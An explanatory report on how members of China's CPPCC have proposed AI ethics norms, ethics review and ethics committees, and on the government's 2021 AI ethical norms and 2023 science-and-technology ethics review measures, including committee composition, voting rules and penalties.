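# Proposals on AI ethics review and ethics bodies in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference

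## How a CPPCC proposal reaches the government and is answered

The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is China's highest political advisory body. It has a National Committee in Beijing, which meets in full every March, and local committees across the country. Since at least 2019, some of its members have asked the government to set ethical norms for artificial intelligence, to have committees examine AI projects on ethical grounds (ethics review), and to create bodies to do this work. They do this through proposals (*ti'an*), written recommendations that a government body must answer once the CPPCC has filed them. The government has meanwhile issued its own norms and review rules. It is hard to establish how much the proposals influenced them, because proposals are not binding and even a favorable reply need not lead to any change.

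### An advisory body beside a legislature

The CPPCC cannot make law. The English text of its charter (CPPCC, 2018) gives it three functions: political consultation, democratic oversight, and taking part in the deliberation of state affairs. The charter also commits every committee to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party. The Party's Central Committee set the terms of consultation in *中国共产党政治协商工作条例* (中共中央, 2022). Under these regulations, the Party leads, and in the CPPCC it consults the smaller legal parties, which China calls democratic parties, and representatives of other parts of society. Those representatives sit in "sectors", such as the one for social welfare and social security.

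The National People's Congress (NPC), which meets in the same weeks of March, is the legislature. Its vice-chairman Li Hongzhong, presenting amendments to the law on deputies, said that deputies belong to the organs of state power and take part in exercising that power under the constitution and the law (李 (2025), in *关于《中华人民共和国全国人民代表大会和地方各级人民代表大会代表法（修正草案）》的说明*). Deputies can also send the government written "suggestions" (*jianyi*), which have a firmer legal footing than CPPCC proposals. In Beijing, for example, rules that the standing committee of the city's people's congress revised in July 2026 describe making a suggestion as a deputy's legal right and handling one as a statutory duty (北京市人大常委会 (2026), *北京市人民代表大会代表建议、批评和意见办理条例*).

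The same government departments handle both suggestions from NPC deputies and proposals from CPPCC members. Beijing's city government, 北京市人民政府 (2014), defined the two separately but put both under a single handling procedure. At national level, State Council departments handled 8,754 suggestions and 4,868 proposals in 2025, according to *SCIO briefing on handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals* (2026) by the state broadcaster CGTN. It also reported that the departments had adopted "more than 4,900 suggestions" from deputies and members together and introduced over 2,200 related policy measures, but that total does not show how many of the 4,900 came from the CPPCC. Press reports often use "suggestion" for both kinds too, so a news item about an AI "suggestion" during the March meetings may concern either body. The author's title (deputy or member) is a safer guide.

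### From draft to written reply

The CPPCC National Committee's Standing Committee revised the national regulations on proposals in August 2025. The National Committee's *2025 highlights* (2026) describe a process that now runs online through submission, review, referral, supervision and feedback. Provincial committees write their own regulations on the national model. Guizhou's regulations, 贵州省政协's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024), allow proposals from members, the parties and people's organisations that take part in the CPPCC, its special committees, its sectors, and the small groups that members form during a full session. A review committee considers each proposal. If it accepts and files the proposal, a handling body (the ministry or local department responsible for the subject) must deal with it and reply in writing.

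When the National Committee screens a proposal, it can file it, merge it with others or convert it into "opinions and suggestions", which do not count as filed proposals. By 8 p.m. on 5 March 2026, the committee had received 5,865 proposals for that year's session. It filed 5,005, merged 451 and converted 409. These figures come from the proposals committee's report on the screening, 全国政协提案委员会's *关于政协十四届四次会议提案审查情况的报告* (2026). Individual members wrote 4,502 of the filed proposals, or 89.9%, and groups wrote the other 503. Members have varied occupations; those who spoke to reporters as the session closed included the president of an opera academy, the chairman of a robotics company and the deputy mayor of a township in Hainan. The committee sorted the filed proposals into five broad fields, the largest being the economy with 2,103, and gave no count for AI or for ethics. It treats proposals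 that arrive after the deadline as ordinary proposals and screens them between sessions.

Several members may ask for much the same thing, and merging their proposals lets the ministries answer them together. Merging also makes it harder to credit a later policy to any one member.

Proposals are assigned after the session. The CPPCC National Committee (2026) held a meeting on 30 March 2026 to launch the handling work, where Shi Taifeng, a vice-chairman of the committee and a member of the Party's Political Bureau, spoke. When a subject involves more than one department, one body leads and another assists. A 2026 proposal for a law on the education of disabled people, though unrelated to AI, shows the more elaborate treatment that a few proposals receive. The social welfare and social security sector submitted it, and the council of the committee's chairpersons chose it as a "key proposal".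 The Ministry of Education led the handling, and the China Disabled Persons' Federation assisted. 王 and 魏 (2026) reported in *特写：托举特殊教育的未来* that members met officials of both bodies at the Federation's offices on 11 September for more than two hours, and that the officials promised to take the ideas back and study them. The National Committee selected 76 key proposals in 2025. The great majority of proposals carry no right to such a meeting, though the regulations encourage members and handling bodies to talk.

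Every proposal must receive a reply, whether or not the government adopts it, according to CGTN's (2025) coverage of the previous year's session. The National Committee's chairman reported at that session that handling bodies had dealt with 99.9% of the 5,091 proposals filed since the 2024 session. State Council departments said they finished all of their 2025 cases on schedule. These figures measure whether proposals were answered, and on time, so a refusal counts as much as a new regulation.

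Local governments specify in some detail who is responsible for answering a proposal. Under Shanghai's rules of June 2026, 上海市人民政府办公厅's *上海市人民政府办理市人大代表建议和市政协提案办法* (2026), the head of each handling body has primary responsibility, a named deputy and office do the work, and the city government's general office coordinates and assesses them. *做好新时代人民政协提案工作 胡文容为市委党校学员作专题报告* (洪, 2026) summarises a lecture in which the chairman of Shanghai's CPPCC committee described the whole cycle as five steps: submitting, filing, handling, supervising and evaluating.

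### Shanghai's answer to proposal 0155

In one Shanghai example, Zhou Liyun submitted proposal 0155 at the first session of the city's fourteenth CPPCC committee, on strengthening ethics education and training and improving the governance of ethics in science and technology. The proposal covered science in general, not only AI. Zhou argued that the city's coordination of ethics governance lagged, that its capacity was weak, and that awareness and education were insufficient. The city's science and technology commission replied on 15 May 2023 in a letter of about five pages, *对市政协十四届一次会议第0155号提案的答复* (上海市科学技术委员会, 2023), and sent copies to the proposal offices of the city government and the CPPCC committee.

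The commission began by calling Zhou's recommendations highly consistent with the central authorities' existing policy document on science ethics and useful "for reference" in Shanghai. It then described at length what the city was already doing. The city's regulation on promoting the AI industry covered science ethics, for instance, and its justice bureau looked for ethics risk assessment and review mechanisms when it vetted draft local laws on AI and biomedicine. After that, the commission addressed the recommendations one at a time, with contributions from the education commission.

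| Zhou's recommendation | Work already done or under way | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Departments should share responsibility for ethics governance | Working rules, liaison arrangements and a division of tasks among departments | Departments would press institutions to apply the coming national review measures |
| Universities should teach students science ethics | A push for ethics committees in medical, life-science and brain-science schools; yearly lectures; a regional forum on research conduct | Continued support, and encouragement to open ethics courses |
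| Training should spread awareness of ethical responsibility | Training in the annual plans of six named bodies; a joint team of lecturers | No separate new step |
| Ethics institutions should play a stronger part | An expert committee with subcommittees for life sciences, medicine and AI; a first training course; a call for experts and research topics | More training; work on norms and guidelines in the same three fields |

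The two items that matter most for AI are the expert committee and the national review measures. The commission wrote that the city's coordination mechanism had already set up the committee. Its members, drawn from science, law, sociology and ethics, were to advise on major policy and, when the mechanism asked them to, investigate serious or difficult cases and recommend how to deal with them. That is a broader and looser job than reviewing individual AI projects before they start. The review measures were not yet final. The science ministry was responsible for them and had already released a draft for public comment, and ten national bodies issued the final text that September. Shanghai was responsible for ensuring that its institutions complied.

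The commission did not claim that Zhou's proposal had led to anything new in the letter. It gave no date for the creation of the expert committee, so there is a small possibility that the city set it up between the proposal and the reply, but it drew no connection between the two. The encouragement of ethics courses is the closest match to Zhou's own wording, but the education commission presented even that as a continuation of its support for universities. Judging by the letter, the city was already moving in the direction Zhou recommended.

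This case doesn't establish national practice, because a city department was answering a member of a city committee. A ministry answering a National Committee member may write at a different length and with different powers. The natural comparison is a reply by the science ministry or the industry ministry to a National Committee proposal on AI ethics. A search found no such reply from the science ministry, and it is unclear whether the industry ministry has published one. Such replies may well exist, since State Council departments answer thousands of proposals a year and the National Committee has published a book of selected proposals with the responses.

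### Grades, and the problem of tracing influence

Many local governments also grade the outcome. Yichun, a city in Jiangxi province, uses three grades. *宜春市政协五届一次会议以来共收到提案1489件* (张, 2026) gives the totals for the fifth term of the city's CPPCC committee. Of the 1,043 proposals sent to handling bodies, 901 (86.4%) were graded "resolved or adopted", 87 (8.3%) were planned for resolution or adoption, and 55 (5.3%) were "for reference" because conditions did not yet allow a solution.

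A proposal can receive the top grade without the government having changed course, so the 86% success rate is less remarkable than it looks. A second letter from Shanghai's science commission, 上海市科学技术委员会's *对市政协十四届三次会议第0039号提案的答复* (2025), is marked "resolved or adopted", the top grade. The member, Yao Wei, had asked for better protection of sensitive information in applications for the city's science awards, through a list of sensitive technologies, a channel for applying on stand-alone computers, and centralised review. The commission described its existing safeguards, called the ideas a good source of reference, and said that it would study them in depth, refine its measures and implement them step by step. Much of the work therefore still lay ahead when the proposal received the top grade, which appears on the letter of the same department that handled it.

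Such a grade shows that the department accepts the request as compatible with its work, whereas "for reference" can be a polite refusal. But the same grade applies whether the department acted because a member asked, was going to act anyway, or had already acted. The copy of the reply to Zhou has no grade on it. The commission could have defended marking it "resolved or adopted", but that grade would not have shown whether Zhou had influenced the city.

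Official accounts describe the effect of some proposals in stronger terms than others. He Baoxiang delivered the annual report for the Standing Committee in March 2026, and it was published alongside figures from the CPPCC's proposals committee (全国政协提案委员会). Its strongest wording is that departments "absorbed" certain proposals when drafting laws, such as one to bring school bullying under the law on public security penalties. The year's results do not mention AI ethics, and they mention AI only once, in a group of proposals on integrating AI with industry, biomanufacturing and nuclear technology that "provided important reference" for policy on new industries. Even for the "absorbed" proposals, the report does not show the member's text alongside the clause supposedly based on it.

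Regional newspapers are bolder and less careful in crediting proposals with results. In Shandong, the provincial CPPCC filed 59 proposals on AI in its 2026 session cycle (12 from groups, 47 from members), and 吕 (2026), in *山东省政协以协商之智点燃AI发展新动能*, credited members with several results. One was a provincial plan for medical AI models, which the health commission reportedly issued after taking up a member's advice. That sequence is at least plausible. But 吕 also answered a logistics executive's concern about freight links by reporting that Shandong had led the country in sea-rail container traffic for eleven years running, a record that began long before the proposal.

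The National Committee names about 2% of filed proposals as outstanding each year, including 100 for 2025. It considers the recommendations of the handling bodies when choosing them (CPPCC National Committee, 2026), so the departments again help to judge their own cases. In *以协商实现治理*, 陈 and 赵 (2021) treated how far proposals become concrete policy as a key measure of the CPPCC's role in governing. They found that proposals gather opinion when a policy begins, supply specific remedies while officials draft it, and open a channel for consultation once it is in force, though quality varied widely between members and between subjects. But they studied proposals that Shanghai's CPPCC committee had selected for its website between 2012 and 2020, a sample that probably favours those the committee was proud of.

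Better evidence of influence would be a department's statement that it changed a measure because of a particular proposal, or a distinctive idea that appears first in the proposal and later in the rule. If the government acted before the member wrote, the dates rule out influence. But a proposal that came before a rule did not necessarily influence it, especially in AI ethics, where ministries, expert committees and CPPCC members were all discussing the same few remedies at the same time.

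## What members have asked for: norms, review and ethics bodies

Members have asked for written AI ethics norms, project reviews, and ethics committees inside companies. Almost everything known about these requests comes from press reports of speeches, interviews and meetings. No full text of a National Committee member's proposal on AI ethics has surfaced, so it is often unclear whether a member filed a proposal or only described the idea to a reporter.

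### Written norms

The best-known early request came from Robin Li (Li Yanhong), chairman and chief executive of the search company Baidu and then a member of the National Committee. He submitted a proposal on AI ethics as the March 2019 sessions opened, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s tech billionaires back ethical rules to guide development of AI*. (Pony Ma of Tencent submitted a separate proposal on technology ethics as an NPC deputy.) Li made his case again on 10 March in a speech to a CPPCC plenary meeting. China Daily's *AI ethics to come into focus as technology develops* (2019) gives the fullest account of what he wanted.

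Li asked government departments to bring together experts from several disciplines, AI companies, industrial users and the public. They would do research and "top-level design", a Chinese policy term for planning a whole system from the centre, to clarify principles on security, privacy and fairness. This work would lead to written guidelines. Li also wanted an evaluation of "relevant issues", but the published summary leaves open who would do it, and the plan gave no one the power to stop a project. Leading companies would apply the principles first, in areas such as autonomous driving and information recommendation, and share what they learned.

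Li argued that machines would soon be more than tools, because they would help people make decisions, or partly replace people, in driving, diagnosis and teaching. He said China was among the leaders in AI research and application but had only just begun to discuss the ethics. China Daily's report of the speech also included his warning that combining personal information with AI could improve services but could expose people's private data if companies handled it badly. He presented ethics as both a competitive advantage for Chinese industry and a protection for the public.

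Baidu had an interest in the outcome. The government had already picked it as one of the country's first national AI champions, so it would presumably have been among the leading companies that Li wanted to set an example. This interest helps explain why his plan relied so much on large companies, but it doesn't discredit the request, since norms would have burdened Baidu too.

Before Li spoke, the State Council's 2017 plan for AI had already set 2020 as the date for the first ethical standards in some fields, as the China Daily report of the speech pointed out. Li was therefore asking the government to carry out something it had already scheduled, but with more people involved. According to the science ministry's announcement (2021), the 2021 Norms appeared on 25 September 2021, two and a half years after the speech. By then Li's published requests had turned to his company's other business.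 In China Daily's *Baidu's Li makes a case for using emerging tech to sustain innovation* (2021), he called for faster commercialisation of autonomous vehicles, and in its *Suggestions and proposals from tech entrepreneurs* (2022), he wanted local governments to allow driverless cars on the road without a safety supervisor.

In March 2026, Wang Jing, a National Committee member and chief executive of Newland Technology Group, again asked for a code. She told the trade newspaper China Electronics News that China lacked a unified ethical standard covering AI from research and design through to use and later revision, and that she wanted a single code with explicit red lines (卢, 2026, *将善治理念贯穿人工智能产业发展全过程*). The 2021 Norms already addressed the management, development, supply and use of AI, so she was probably asking for something more precise or more binding. Unlike Li, she also proposed changing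 researchers' incentives by having institutions assess their ethical work and control of risk as well as their technical results.

### Company committees and the consultations of 2020

In 2020 the CPPCC organised its own inquiry into the ethics and law of AI. Two vice-chairmen of the National Committee, Chen Xiaoguang and Wang Yongqing, led members of its Committee on Social and Legal Affairs through Anhui and Jiangsu provinces from 13 to 18 September. They visited AI firms in Suzhou and Wuxi and a group of car manufacturers, and held a symposium with local departments. China Daily's *Committee on Social and Legal Affairs explores AI-related ethical and legal issues* (2020) names the members who disagreed.

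Zhang Dafang, a member of the CPPCC's Standing Committee, made the only clear statement in favour of company ethics committees. "It is good for enterprises to establish ethics committees," Zhang said, adding that self-discipline and self-governance by companies and industries were also very important. It is unclear from the report whether Zhang meant committees that could block a product or only advise managers, and whether they would include outsiders.

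Much of the discussion concerned data. Tan Jianfeng, who works in network security, opposed using a face or other biometric information as the only proof of identity, and argued that nobody should keep such data on a cloud platform because no platform is completely secure. The visits to carmakers raised the problem of liability when a machine's decision causes an accident. The designer, producer, distributor and user may all be liable, and the system's complexity makes it hard to decide between them. To address the privacy risks of intelligent driving, the team recommended moral self-discipline by companies and legislation against the abuse and leakage of data.

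Three months later, members and officials discussed the subject at a biweekly consultation session, a National Committee meeting devoted to a single topic. Wang Yang, then the National Committee's chairman, presided over the session on 23 December. Eleven members spoke and nearly 60 others commented online, according to Xinhua's *China's political advisors discuss AI ethical rules, laws* (2020). They recommended more research on property rights in data and laws for particular uses of AI, including face recognition, speech synthesis and autonomous driving. They also said that companies should take more responsibility for personal information and that China should work with other countries on universal ethical rules for AI.

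The items in Xinhua's list are closer to separate legislation for each technology than to an ethics system for AI as a whole. The list doesn't mention company ethics committees or prior review of projects, though someone may have raised them, since the report condenses some 70 contributions into two paragraphs.

### Review before and during development

The clearest requests for ethics review date from 2026. In her March interview, Wang Jing asked for a review mechanism and for public platforms that would offer ethics review, risk assessment and technical advice. Her reason was that few people understand both AI and the relevant ethics and law, so a company that wants a competent review may have nowhere to get one. She also said that some companies were afraid to use AI because the rules were unclear, while others used it however they liked.

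The shared platforms are the most distinctive part of her request. They resemble the service centres in the 2026 AI Measures, which ten departments issued on 20 March, after the newspaper's 10 March edition. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because the government had already circulated a draft that let organisations set up ethics committees or outsource the work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. 卢 reported Wang's ideas without mentioning a filed proposal.

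In September 2026, Xu Xiaolan, a member of the CPPCC's Standing Committee and a full-time vice-chair of the China Zhi Gong Party (one of the democratic parties), called for a permanent mechanism for ethics review. *人类如何驾驭人工智能？* (易 and 杨, 2026) records the *People's Daily* interview with her and four other members, the first part of a series in which members discuss AI. Xu wanted review to come at the start of a project, with ethical assessment as the "first gate" of research and development, to prevent algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and malicious manipulation at the source. Companies and research institutes would carry the main responsibility, and the public would have channels for supervising them.

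Describing review as a gate suggests that reviewers can refuse approval, so Xu's request seems to go further than Li's guidelines or Zhang's support for company committees. She did not say what would happen to a developer who ignored a refusal, or who would check a committee that approved everything. Her remarks came six months after the 2026 AI Measures, so they cannot have prompted those rules, though they can support them or ask for them to be applied more strictly.

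Xu was the only one of the five to ask for ethics review. The others talked about security, robotics, technology for disabled people and sharing AI internationally. The third part of the series, published on 19 November, was about AI in education.

### The missing request for a national AI ethics committee

Four searches in Chinese found no named proposal, from a member or a group, for a national ethics committee devoted to AI. This is far from conclusive, because the searches covered only one of the eight democratic parties by name, the China Association for Promoting Democracy, and the National Committee does not publish most proposals. One of the other seven parties could easily have submitted such a proposal.

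Members may also have seen no need to ask for a new national body, because China has had a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission since 2019, and its remit covers every field of science, including AI. A member who wanted stronger national oversight could ask for more from that commission instead of proposing a new one. Li's 2019 plan comes closest to proposing a national body, but he described a government-led research effort that did not include a standing committee.

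The democratic parties make requests about AI under their own names. In May 2026 a Shaanxi newspaper published written statements to a provincial CPPCC consultation on "AI Plus", including two from the provincial committee of the Revolutionary Committee of the Chinese Kuomintang. One was about AI in culture and tourism. In the other, on the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), the party committee asked for layered liability, so that someone would have to answer for an accident and compensate the victim. An ethics committee would not be the body to settle who is liable after an injury.

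### More common requests: legislation, security and industry

Most of what members say about AI has little to do with ethics bodies. Before the March 2025 sessions, Li Jinghong, a professor at Tsinghua University, planned to propose an AI Promotion Law, according to Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics* (2025). He believed public anger over self-driving taxis, fears for jobs and the illegal abuse of AI were holding the technology back. His law would promote the use of AI, protect employment, and address copyright and the supply of good data. Zhang Yi, a lawyer and member from Shanghai, wanted legislation because of discriminatory algorithms, privacy violations and weak data security, according to China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025). He also prioritized a security framework, since hacked AI systems could endanger personal information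 and even national security.

Members who run companies often ask for help with the problems their companies work on. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity firm Qi An Xin, told China Electronics News in March 2026 that AI needed "guardrails" set in advance, meaning clear compliance rules and protection against poisoned data, hijacked robots and other attacks. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, proposed an industry plan that month whose six elements included electricity, computing power and security, according to China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026). He Han, chairman of a digital entertainment and data company, focused on long-term investment, shared software for Chinese chips, and basic research.

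A member may raise an ethical problem without proposing a way to address it. Xu Lijin, who chairs a robotics group in Wuhu, listed five obstacles to humanoid robots for China Electronics News (2025). One was that the robots could injure people, leak data and raise ethical questions because they resemble humans, while the regulatory framework remained incomplete. None of his three recommendations dealt with the ethical problem. He asked for support for the first machines of a new type, government help in finding places to try them out, and a shared library of data from those places.

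The National Committee's own agenda in 2026 had a similar balance. On 31 July its chairman, Wang Huning, presided over a biweekly consultation session on "AI Plus", the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. Twelve members spoke, and officials from the state planning commission and the science and industry ministries briefed them. According to the summary by CPPCC (2026), members called for better industrial planning, improved regulation, regular monitoring and early warning of risks, and a fair system of global AI governance. The summary does not mention ethics review or ethics committees, partly because the session was about putting AI to use, whereas the December 2020 session was about ethics and law.

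### How binding the rules should be

Members have differed on who should make AI developers behave well. In 2020, Zhang Dafang said it should largely be the companies themselves. Zhao Zhiyun, who directed an AI research centre under the science ministry and spoke during the same trip, argued this more fully. She thought legislation should establish only basic, broad criteria, and that China badly lacked self-discipline in the industry. Because companies were busy claiming market share, she also wanted considerable official supervision, with the government encouraging the good companies, pressing the rest to improve, and setting boundaries and standards.

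Wei Qingsong, a National Committee member on the trip, was more worried about the law itself. He urged caution over comprehensive AI legislation, asked for careful thought about the boundary between public and private rights, and warned that rigid laws made too early could stifle innovation. The survey team's members agreed that AI completed the tasks people gave it and had no sense of autonomy, which made it easier to wait. That assumption has held up poorly, and delay is riskier when a system can act before anyone has checked its output. In the September 2026 interview, Zhou Hongyi said that the task had once been to stop models from saying the wrong thing and was now also to stop agents from doing the wrong thing. He wanted limits on the data and tools an agent could reach, human confirmation of its key actions, and the ability to audit or interrupt it throughout.

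Other members on the 2020 trip had already doubted that companies could regulate themselves. Wang Pengfei said that key questions about data could not be left to them. Chen Zhimin, a deputy chairman of the Committee on Social and Legal Affairs, pointed to the large amount of data sold illegally and complained that whoever collected data ended up monopolising it. An ethics committee inside such a company would have to judge a practice that made money for its employer.

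Wang Jing and Xu Xiaolan want review to be a regular part of development because they think the harm often starts there. Wang said that some institutions treated ethics as an accessory to technical progress, so systems left the laboratory with risks built in. Her point about companies too unsure of the rules to use AI is a fair reply to Wei, since vague expectations can hold back innovation as rigid laws can. She also made some allowance for his concern by proposing a mechanism for tolerating and correcting ethical mistakes. The shortage of experts she described weakens the argument. If every developer had to pass a review next year, many of the reviewers would probably be inexperienced, and the reviews either slow or superficial.

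In March 2025, Lü Hongbing, a National Committee member and the supervisor general of the All-China Lawyers Association, argued in Global Times' *It’s imperative to ramp up generative AI legislation to support tech innovation* (2025) that generative AI needed legislation because moral and ethical constraints were not enough. In examples he drew from legal practice, swindlers had imitated the faces and voices of people's old classmates, and a bereaved family had asked whether an AI-generated video of their relative, made by a former employer, violated the dead person's rights. Ethics review might have made some of these tools safer, but it could not have settled whether the family had a legal claim.

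Like Wei, Lü thought that such a fast-changing technology was hard to legislate for, but he concluded that China should start with a smaller law. He proposed "small, fast, and agile" administrative regulations, which the State Council can issue without a vote of the NPC, for generative AI alone. They would set out the rights and duties of developers, service providers, users and regulators, require developers to screen their training data, and have people re-examine content that a system had flagged. Lü also wanted "socialist core values" at the centre of the regulations, so the legal duties would cover the political and moral content of AI output as well as harm to individuals.

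## The 2021 ethical norms and the 2023 review measures

China built its general system for the ethics of science and technology between 2019 and 2023. Most of it applies to every field of research, so an AI laboratory works under many of the same rules as a gene-editing laboratory. Only the 2021 Norms are specific to AI, and they have the least force.

### A national commission with an AI subcommittee

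The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission was probably created in response to a scandal in biology. The Party's reform commission, which Xi Jinping heads, approved the plan for it in July 2019. Less than a year earlier, a Chinese scientist had caused an international outcry by claiming to have made the world's first genome-edited babies, according to a *Nature* report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Robin Li had asked for AI guidelines in March 2019, but the idea of a national ethics body was older. Zhai Xiaomei, a medical ethics adviser to the National Health Commission, spoke of long-standing calls for a top-level committee to supervise research in China Daily's *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (2019).

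The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council set out the commission's duties in March 2022, in *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (the 2022 Opinions). The commission was to guide and coordinate the national system and draw up a list of high-risk research. Its member institutions would write norms and organise review and oversight, and the science ministry would run its secretariat. Ministries and local governments had to report to the commission regularly and accept its supervision. The commission also examined and passed new rules for ethics review in medicine and the life sciences before four departments issued them in February 2023.

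A month later the commission lost much of this standing. Under the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), which CSET translated, the Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to lead technology policy. The ethics commission became "an academic and professional expert committee" under this new body and was no longer a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council. In September the new central commission, rather than the ethics commission, consented to the official Chinese text of the 2023 Measures. Under the Measures, the science ministry oversees ethics review nationally and publishes the list of high-risk research. It should listen to the ethics commission's advice on important matters.

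The commission's AI Ethics Subcommittee wrote the *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research*, which cover devices that link the brain to a machine. The guidelines urge moderation, especially in enhancing healthy people. In a notice of 2 February 2024, the science ministry offered them to research institutions for reference only.

A CPPCC member who wants a national body to advise on AI ethics therefore already has one. However, nothing in these texts gives the commission or its subcommittee the power to approve or stop a project, so neither is the national authority that a member might want to examine AI projects.

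### What the 2021 Norms require

The National Governance Committee for New Generation AI, an expert committee, issued the 2021 Norms in September 2021. They apply to individuals, companies and other organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI. "Management" includes making policy, setting standards and supervising others, so the Norms cover officials as well as companies. "Use" includes buying and operating AI products, so they also cover ordinary consumers.

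Six basic requirements apply to everyone: improve human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, take responsibility, and learn about AI ethics. The requirement on control is the most concrete, as people must be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and halt a system. The requirement on responsibility makes humans ultimately accountable for what AI does. Which of the other 18 requirements apply depends on the activity.

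| Activity | Specific requirements |
|---|---|
| Management (5) | Govern flexibly; set an example; use power properly; guard against risks; include different interests |
| Research and development (4) | Exercise self-discipline; improve data quality; make systems safer and more transparent; avoid bias and discrimination |
| Supply (4) | Respect market rules; control quality; protect users' rights; prepare for emergencies |
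| Use (5) | Use AI for good purposes; avoid misuse; do not use it illegally or maliciously; report problems; learn to use it competently |

The *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) require suppliers to ensure that users are "clearly informed that AI technology is used" (in an English translation). Suppliers must also explain what the product can and cannot do and give users an easy way to leave the AI mode. For example, a bank that answers customers through a chatbot would have to tell them at the start that they are talking to a machine and provide something like a button that transfers them to a member of staff. A sentence deep in the terms of service would hardly be enough. But the Norms don't specify how prominent the notice must be or how long a customer may have to wait for a person, so the bank would largely judge its own compliance.

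The 2021 Norms give no one the job of checking compliance. The expert committee interprets them and guides their implementation, while government departments, companies and universities "may" write more detailed rules based on them. The Norms contain no inspection procedure, complaints channel or penalty. They forbid some conduct in strong language, such as using AI to endanger national security, but any punishment would have to come from other laws.

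Under the Norms, developers should also examine their own work and strengthen ethics review when they collect data and design algorithms, but the Norms do not specify who the reviewers are or whether they can refuse a project. A company could therefore follow the Norms without submitting its work to anyone outside the development team.

### From advice to assigned duties in 2022

The 2022 Opinions set out who was responsible for what. Wu (2022), in the *People's Daily* article *China issues guideline to ensure use of science and technology for good*, described them as the country's first national-level guideline of their kind. The science ministry had released a draft in July 2021, two months before the 2021 Norms came out, so the government's plan for a stronger system was not a response to any failure of the Norms. Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen (2021), in *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, similarly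 recommended extending the supervision of AI in stages as the technology advanced, and improving ethics oversight bodies at several levels.

Under the Opinions, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies have the main responsibility for ethics in their own work. Project leaders must keep their research within the scope an ethics committee has approved. Ministries and local governments supervise the committees, organise expert checks of high-risk reviews and investigate major cases. The Opinions also made AI, along with medicine and the life sciences, a priority for ethical guidelines and for research on new legislation.

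Under the 2023 measures, a ministry, funder or employer can order the person responsible for a violation to correct or stop the work. It can also recover the funding, withdraw awards and professional qualifications, and bar the person from government-funded research for a time. Officials and Party members face discipline as well. Most of these sanctions would hurt a university scientist more than a private AI company that pays for its own research, although an order to stop could hurt either.

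The Opinions are a policy document and left most of the procedure to later rules. For instance, they did not specify how many people should sit on an ethics committee or how it should vote.

### Which projects need review, and who needs a committee

The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) provided that procedure. The science ministry issued them with nine other bodies, including the industry ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a committee of the Central Military Commission. The ten bodies signed the Measures on 7 September and brought them into force on 1 December. The official aim was to deal with unclear responsibilities and nonstandard procedures, according to Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023). Lawyers at Han Kun said in *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (2023) that the earlier documents had been mostly broad guidance without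 workable rules, and warned companies that they might now need their own ethics committees.

Article 2 requires review of research that involves people, their biological samples or their personal data, and of research on laboratory animals. It also requires review of other work that may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development, and of anything else for which another law or national rule requires it. This scope is wide enough that a company training a model on customers' personal data to predict who will miss a loan payment would probably need a review, even if it never runs an experiment on anyone.

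Article 4 requires an organisation to set up its own ethics committee only if it both works in a field such as life sciences, medicine or AI and does research involving "sensitive" areas of ethics. Other organisations may set one up if they need it. CSET's English translation of the 2022 Opinions has "or" between the two conditions, which would require every organisation doing AI research to set up a committee. But another English version has "and", and the Chinese text of the 2023 Measures also combines the conditions. Jiang (2023), in *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*, read the rule the same way.

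The 2023 Measures do not define "sensitive". They list seven kinds of high-risk research that need a second examination, but they do not limit "sensitive" to those seven. A lender could therefore argue that its credit model is routine, while a regulator could reply that a system that may discriminate against poor borrowers is plainly sensitive.

An organisation that has no committee, or whose committee cannot review a project adequately, must commission another qualified committee in writing. The same applies to researchers who do not belong to any organisation. A small company may therefore not need its own committee but still have to get its projects reviewed.

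### How a committee decides

Researchers start a review by assessing the risks themselves, using a method their organisation's ethics committee drew up. If the project falls under article 2, its leader applies to the committee with a research plan, an account of the risks and how to control them, an emergency plan, and details of funding, conflicts of interest and data sources.

The committee must have at least seven members, including scientific peers and experts in fields such as ethics and law. It must include both men and women and at least one person from outside the organisation. The organisation must provide staff, an office and money, and protect the committee's independence.

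The committee checks whether an AI project handles data lawfully and protects users' rights, and whether its algorithms follow principles of fairness, transparency, reliability and controllability. These criteria resemble the 2021 Norms, but under the 2023 measures a committee must apply them before it can approve a project. It can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask to see it again after changes, or refuse it with reasons. It normally has 30 days to decide, and an applicant who objects can appeal only to the same committee.

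At least five members must attend, and two-thirds of those present must agree, so four votes can be enough. Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, compared this with the medical review rules of February 2023, which require the agreement of more than half of all members, or eleven votes in a committee of twenty. They thought the lower requirement suited new committees and smaller institutions outside medicine. It also allows a small part of a large committee to approve a proposal.

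Two committee members can review a project with minimal risk, or a small change to an approved one, under a simplified procedure. If they reach a negative opinion, disagree with each other or have doubts, the case goes to a full meeting. In an emergency, the committee should finish its review within 72 hours.

After approving a project, the committee must review it again, generally within 12 months, and can suspend or terminate it. Organisations must register a new ethics committee on a national platform within 30 days and report on its work by 31 March each year. These requirements give the science ministry a record of who is reviewing research, which the 2021 Norms did not provide.

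### Expert re-review and penalties

Projects on the list of seven need a second examination. Two of the entries plainly concern AI:

- algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social awareness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where there are risks to safety or personal health.

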